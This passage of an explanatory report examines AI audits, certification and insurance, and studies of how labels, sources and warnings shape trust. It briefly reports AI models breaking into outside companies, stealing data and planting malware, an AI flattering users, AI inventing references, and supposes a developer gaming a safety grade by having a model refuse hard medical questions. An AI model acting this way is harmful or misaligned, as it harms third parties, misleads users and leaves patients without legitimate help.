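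AIUC is in an awkward position because it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Lenny Zeltser, a security specialist, compares it to the credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if certified agents failed. That gives them a real incentive to certify carefully, as long as the insurance covers losses large enough to matter to the company. AIUC also helps fund Brundage's institute, and two of its staff are among his many co-authors on a paper about auditing, so the case for linking audits to insurance comes partly from people who would profit from it.

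An insurer can learn how often customer-service agents give wrong prices because there are many small losses to count, but it has no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened. Brundage and colleagues accept that insurance will mostly help with the everyday risks of using AI systems. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their ordinary policies altogether.

Verification can also be a condition of selling at all. In the EU, developers that follow the Code of Practice normally need outside evaluators for the riskiest models, and the AI Office can remove a model from the market. The benefit of an evaluation to those developers therefore includes whatever they earn in Europe. The incentive is weaker in Illinois, where the penalty for skipping an audit is a fine rather than a ban.

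Finally, audits may prevent expensive accidents. An audit that costs $1 million pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a $100 million accident by one percentage point. The British and American institutes have caught problems before release, but it is hard to say what those problems would have cost. Developers also don't bear all the losses from an accident. Freedman and Hadfield recall that Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies, stole data from one and planted malware in another, months before Anthropic noticed. Better checks would have helped those three companies first. An accident can also hurt careful competitors. Brundage and colleagues cite the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident as the kind of event that can set back a whole industry.

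### Narrower products and limited releases

Developers don't have to choose between launching a model to everyone unchecked and holding it back until an audit is finished.

| Approach | Example | What the seller gives up | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower product | ElevenLabs' certified voice agents | A certificate that covers other uses | A new tool or model version makes the tests out of date |
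| Release to selected users | Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026 | Some sales in the first weeks | Later users find uses that the early ones didn't |
| Tiered access | Gemini 4 models on different subscriptions in November 2026 | Sales of the strongest model to people on cheaper plans | A harmful user pays for the higher tier |
| Audit after release | METR's review of the risks of Anthropic's mid-July models | Staff time and some control over criticism | Harm occurs before the auditor reports |

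A narrow product is the easiest to verify because it has few enough uses to test each one separately. But the certificate covers less than a buyer might assume. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. A narrow product such as a voice agent may also run on someone else's general-purpose model and inherit faults from it.

Releasing a model to selected users first can produce better evidence than laboratory tests, at less risk than a full launch. If a model fails once in 10,000 tasks and 1,000 early users each give it ten tasks a day, the developer would see about 21 failures in three weeks. An immediate launch to ten million users would produce about 10,000 failures a day at the same rate of use. The early release helps only if someone examines those 21 failures before the wider one. Carbon's restricted launch gave Google time to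 do this, but Google may equally have restricted it because it was short of computing power. By the time Neon came out, anyone with a Google AI Ultra subscription could use Carbon.

Tiers improve safety only if they separate people by risk. The Gemini 4 tiers that Willison describes separate people by what they pay: everyone gets Hydrogen, Pro and Ultra subscribers get Neon, and only Ultra subscribers get Carbon. A subscription doesn't show whether a user is a hospital or a thief. Vetting users would take longer than selling them subscriptions. According to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026), an automated summary, Google released the cybersecurity version of Neon through a more restricted route than the ordinary version. If so, Google accepted fewer sales of its most easily misused version and kept the rest of the market. In testimony to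 the US Senate in April, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) said that AI companies have to manage this trade-off between preventing misuse and making their products easy to use.

An audit after release costs the seller the least but also protects early users the least. METR thought Anthropic's mid-July models might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and that view would have been more useful before anyone used the models. Brundage nonetheless doubts that it will often be right to require government approval before AI is released. His view is easier to accept for a small update to a chatbot than for a model that can break into other people's computers.

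### A larger market, or a lead for unaudited rivals

The best commercial case for verification is that uncertainty now keeps customers from using AI where it would be valuable. A hospital that can't judge how reliable an AI translator is may keep telephoning interpreters, even if the AI is better. If a credible audit persuaded such customers to buy, the developer could earn far more than the audit cost. Insurers could price the remaining risk, and small businesses could use the same evidence as large ones. The gains would be greatest if every leading developer took part, because an accident at one careless company would be less likely to frighten away everyone's customers.

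Opponents can reply that audits protect large companies from competition. A fee that Google would hardly notice could be a serious expense for a startup. Laws can exempt small developers, as those in California and Illinois largely do, but a bank that insists on certified suppliers may not. Established companies also have more staff to help write the standards, and may favour tests their own products already pass.

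Audited companies also risk losing ground to rivals that skip the process. Brundage and colleagues concede that responsible developers may be at a disadvantage if only some developers take part, and they note that independent assessment is less common in China. An American business can already download a cheap Chinese model that nobody has audited. If its developer had trained it partly on the answers of an audited American model, that developer could offer similar skills without paying for the same safeguards.

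The opponents have better figures on speed and price. Google's releases show how quickly a model can lose its value, and a month's delay is costly. The argument that verification enlarges the market relies more on the comparison with cloud computing and on companies' accounts of their own certificates. But Google's release dates don't show that audits cause delay. METR's study of Anthropic ended in October, and on 18 November the company's Claude Fable 5.2 was the top model on Artificial Analysis's index. This is only one case, and no release had to wait for the result, because METR was studying the company's research while work on its models continued. Still, the case suggests that a developer can let auditors examine the company without losing its lead. Holding back every model for review would be riskier, especially if competitors abroad didn't have to wait.

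## Whether verified information changes trust

An audit can enlarge the market for AI only if customers believe it. Researchers have tested how people respond to labels, certificates and explanations, and economists have studied what happened when Los Angeles put hygiene grades in restaurant windows. Verified information could lead people to trust AI more, help them tell good systems from bad ones, or lead companies to improve because someone is watching.

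Suppose hospitals are choosing among 100 careful translators and 100 careless ones. These figures are invented.

| | Careful translators they trust | Careless translators they trust | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The same seal on every product | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Accurate grades | 80% | 20% | 50% |

The seal raises trust by 20 points, but hospitals choose no better than before. The grades leave average trust unchanged but steer hospitals towards the careful products. O'Neill, who wants trust that is "intelligently placed", would prefer the grades. Many of the experiments on AI report only average trust, and by that measure the seal would look like a success and the grades a failure.

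### Labels and certificates

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which a simple certification label raised people's trust in AI systems and their intention to use them. Labels that listed the principles behind the certificate worked better than plain ones. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted unlabelled ones less, so a voluntary scheme could hurt uncertified companies even if their products are no worse. The participants were responding to scenarios, and the first experiment had only 128 people, recruited through social media and direct messages. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023), which surveyed 302 people, also found that labels raised trust, especially when the stakes were high.

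A larger experiment found almost no effect. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. One group got an AI adviser called FinBot with no information about its quality. A second group read that TÜV, an inspection body best known in Germany for testing cars, had certified FinBot, and a third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed it worked correctly. A fourth group got a certified human adviser.

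On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.16 for the plain FinBot, 3.06 for the certified one and 3.04 for the proven one. These differences could be due to chance, and the quality information explained only 0.3% of the variation in trust. People did feel they understood the proven FinBot better. They also gave it slightly more money, about €56,000 on average compared with €52,000 for the plain one, but this difference could also be due to chance.

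The descriptions may have weakened the effect of the certificate and the proof by including their limits. They contained caveats that the certificate didn't ensure FinBot worked correctly and that the proof didn't ensure proper standards and processes, which most advertisements would leave out. The money was also imaginary, and few people know what a mathematical proof about software involves.

Participants cared much more about results. The researchers told half of them that the adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher among those told of a gain, a very large difference for this kind of experiment. The researchers had told participants that market conditions were partly responsible, and a good adviser can lose money in a bad market. Participants therefore gave more weight to a single result than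 to evidence that can be a better guide to an adviser's quality.

It also matters who issues the certificate. An earlier study, *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), found that seals had no general effect on trust in AI, but did raise it among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. The people interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) likewise based their trust mainly on the responsible authority and on their own experience with AI systems. An unknown auditing firm may therefore do little for public trust, however good its audits are.

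Graded labels have given the best evidence so far that people can use a label to tell products apart. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) showed 102 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with low, medium or high ratings for data security and privacy. Trust rose with the rating, and so did the price people said they would pay. They trusted unlabelled products about as much as medium-rated ones, so without labels they trusted the worst products too much and the best too little. The ratings were made up for the experiment, so the results show that people follow a label but not that they would notice a false one.

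### Explanations, sources and warnings

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested whether people notice false evidence. They showed AI-written search answers to 4,927 people, a sample representative of American adults, and randomly varied what came with them. References raised trust just as much when the links were broken or invented by the AI as when they were valid. People who trusted the answers more also spent less time examining them.

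By contrast, people trusted the answers less when colours marked how confident the AI was in each passage, even if some of the marks showed high confidence. A company that wanted only to raise trust would therefore add references of any quality and hide its system's uncertainty. A general explanation of how AI search works made no difference on average, though it made people who had never used generative AI more willing to share the answers. The explanation was Google's own text, which described the system as relying on "high quality web results".

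Explanations of particular answers can be more persuasive. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that people trusted an AI code reviewer significantly more when it fully explained its judgements than when it gave no explanation. The questionnaire covered, among other things, whether they felt they would get the right answers, which doesn't show whether they did.

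*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) measured how much people relied on right and wrong answers. Explanations increased reliance on both, while sources increased it on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Contradictions inside an explanation also made people less likely to accept wrong answers, which suggests that explanations can be riskier when they are consistent. The finding about sources seems to conflict with Li and Aral's result because the two experiments tested different things. A source can expose a wrong answer if it contains the right one and the user reads it. Li and Aral's participants saw the same answers whether the references were real or not, so only those who checked the references would have had a reason to react differently.

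Warnings may change what people think of a system more than what they do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a 2,610-person experiment on an AI that tended to agree with its users. A label disclosing only that it was an AI made no detectable difference. Warnings about its flattery lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but its advice still influenced people almost as much. If an audit showed that the translator was weak on drug doses, hospital staff who were warned might likewise trust it less but still follow it.

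Disclosing AI use can also lower trust in the person who discloses it. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found this consistently across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The software vendor Datbot's *AI transparency with customers* puts the drop at 18% among investors judging an advertiser and 20% among graphic designers' clients. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, but it fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI. A clinic that expects nobody to find out therefore has a reason not to disclose its AI translator. A disclosure law would weaken that incentive, though patients might still trust the clinic less for complying.

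### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Evidence on whether companies improve comes mostly from other industries. The best-known case began in November 1997, when a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. The county already inspected its restaurants about twice a year. From January 1998, inspectors also gave each restaurant a card for its window, with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Some cities made restaurants display the card, and others let them choose.

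Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed inspection results and tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to changes in its hygiene score. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average one. It rose by about 0.7% at B-grade restaurants and fell by about 1% at C-grade restaurants. Inspection scores rose by 5.3% where display was compulsory and by 3.9% where it was voluntary.

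Higher hygiene scores could reflect cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. Jin and Leslie's main evidence for cleaner kitchens was that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that nearly 30 places around the world later adopted restaurant grades. They also report that people cited the drop in admissions in 61% of the debates they identified.

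Ho and colleagues then showed that the result doesn't hold up. The original hospital data began in 1995, just after the peak of the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history. The outbreak had mainly hit the south of the state, so admissions there were already falling before restaurant grading began. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, ran the original model on their own version of the data. Compulsory grades appeared to cut food-related admissions in Los Angeles by about 27%, but the model showed about the same fall in the rest of Southern California, which had introduced no grades.

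Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply, but accepted that the fall in Los Angeles did not differ significantly from the fall in the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho find this implausible because the region covers ten counties and more than 55,000 square miles, and the supposed effect appeared everywhere within the first three months, before inspectors could have visited most of Los Angeles's 20,000 restaurants. Investigators had traced much of the outbreak to a single egg farm, and reforms to egg production are a more likely cause of the decline.

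Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the other two findings, so nobody has overturned them. The revenue result is good evidence that customers noticed the cards and acted on them. The rise in scores is harder to interpret, because the illness data no longer help rule out lenient inspection as the cause. *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (Food Safety News, 2018) describes a later study, which found that the city's salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year compared with the rest of the state after grading began. That is encouraging, but the same kind of comparison misled researchers in Los Angeles.

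AI is harder to grade than a restaurant kitchen. Almost every diner wants to avoid food poisoning, but a hospital and a games studio want different things from the same model. Leslie warned of this problem with health insurers in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005). Their customers want different things, so one grade wouldn't mean the same to all of them, and insurers might chase the grade even if it measured the wrong things. Ho and colleagues cite a study which concluded that report cards on heart surgery did more harm than good because of how hospitals selected patients. A developer could similarly improve its model's safety grade by making the model refuse difficult medical questions, which would leave some patients without an answer.

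### When a certified company fails

Certifiers can lose trust along with the companies they approve. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. The following month its auditor, Arthur Andersen, admitted that its own staff had destroyed Enron documents, and clients began to leave. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, and another client, the telecoms company WorldCom, disclosed that it had misreported billions of dollars. By the end of August Andersen had stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm did not recover.

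The criminal case also gave clients a practical reason to leave, since their auditor might lose its licence, so it is impossible to say how much of this was due to lost trust. But companies with honest accounts had to find new auditors too, so the damage spread well beyond Enron. If one firm audited most leading AI developers, a single serious failure could discredit all its reports.

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether a product loses more trust after a failure if it is certified. OwnYourAI summarises research in which unreliable performance reduced trust in a certified AI system more than in an uncertified one, because people had expected more of it. Tausch and colleagues found no clear sign of this effect after FinBot's losses. They also point to a 1999 study in which an accountants' seal, meant to certify a website's security and business practices, raised shoppers' expectations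 of the products on sale. A hospital could make the same mistake if it took a certificate for data security as evidence that the translator gets doses right.

### An audit nobody reads, and a seal everybody believes

Suppose an auditor finds that an AI translator leaves the English word "once" in Spanish prescriptions, where it means "eleven". The supplier fixes the error, and the auditor publishes a sound 200-page report that no hospital or patient opens. The translator is safer, but nobody trusts it any more than before. Los Angeles was in roughly this position before 1998, because inspectors scored every restaurant kitchen but the scores didn't affect where customers spent their money. An unread audit can still be worth paying for, because the supplier has to deal with its findings. In Gujarat, factories cut their emissions when auditors reported more honestly to the regulator, although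 the public saw nothing new.

If any translator could buy a seal without being tested, and everybody believed the seal, trust would rise but the translators would be no better. If one of them made a serious error in every 1,000 prescriptions, and the seal doubled its use from 10,000 prescriptions a year to 20,000, its serious errors would also double, from ten to 20. Polls would show public trust recovering in the same year. In a small, real example from Li and Aral's study, invented references raised trust without making any answer more accurate.

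Verification therefore does not always increase trust. It can make a system more trustworthy without changing how much people trust it, and something that only looks like verification can raise trust in a bad system. A poll showing more trust therefore can't establish that a verification scheme works. Better evidence would be that customers had moved from products that failed audits to those that passed, as diners in Los Angeles seem to have moved towards restaurants with an A for hygiene.

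Frequent users may not notice the difference on their own. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a summer survey of 5,154 adults. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics of AI, compared with 59% of all respondents. But when the researchers asked respondents to judge 12 statements about AI, daily users got 49% right and the whole sample got 48%.

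### Concerns an audit doesn't reach

In June 2026, 89% of 1,690 American adults supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment, according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). But people can support a rule without trusting the companies that follow it, and few pollsters ask what would raise trust.

Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* surveyed 1,000 adults online in August 2026. In it, 55% of respondents and 72% of daily users said a slowdown in AI development would increase their trust in AI models. Among supporters of a pause, 21% most wanted data privacy and security addressed, 20% chose safety and loss of control, and 16% chose accuracy. Only 10% chose job losses. Auditors can examine the first three concerns, at least in part, and these account for 57% of the answers. People can be poor judges of what would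 change their minds, but these answers suggest that audits would address much of what worries supporters of a pause.

Other polls point to concerns that audits don't address. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% of respondents expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years. Few people in Just Capital's survey put jobs first, but many evidently worry about them. A good audit could even strengthen this worry, because if an auditor shows that the AI translator is as accurate as an interpreter, the hospital has a better reason to stop paying interpreters.

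The power of AI companies is another such concern. In a March 2026 poll, 47% of Americans said that the people or organisations leading AI development did not represent their interests, up from 37% in the same pollster's survey a year earlier, and only 5% said that they did (Quinnipiac University, 2026). An auditor can check whether a company keeps its promises, but people who object to a few companies making such large decisions may object just as much when those companies are honest. Giving the public some say in who does the checking would probably help, but Americans don't agree on who that should be. In Just Capital's survey, the most popular choice was a federal agency like the one that approves medicines, with 23%, while 20% weren't sure.

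Proof that AI is accurate may not be enough to earn trust. In the same Quinnipiac University poll, most people said they would still want a human involved in reading medical scans if AI had proved more accurate. They may doubt the proof, or want somebody they can question and hold responsible. A hospital could keep someone on call to interpret scans, which would reassure some patients more than another certificate of the AI's accuracy.

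Audits are more useful for concerns about the pace of change. If companies or governments agreed to slow down, outsiders would need to check that nobody was secretly training a larger model, which is why Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies. But an auditor can't decide how fast AI should develop. In Just Capital's survey, 40% thought losing American technological or military dominance would be a major problem if development paused, so a verified slowdown would reassure some people and alarm others.
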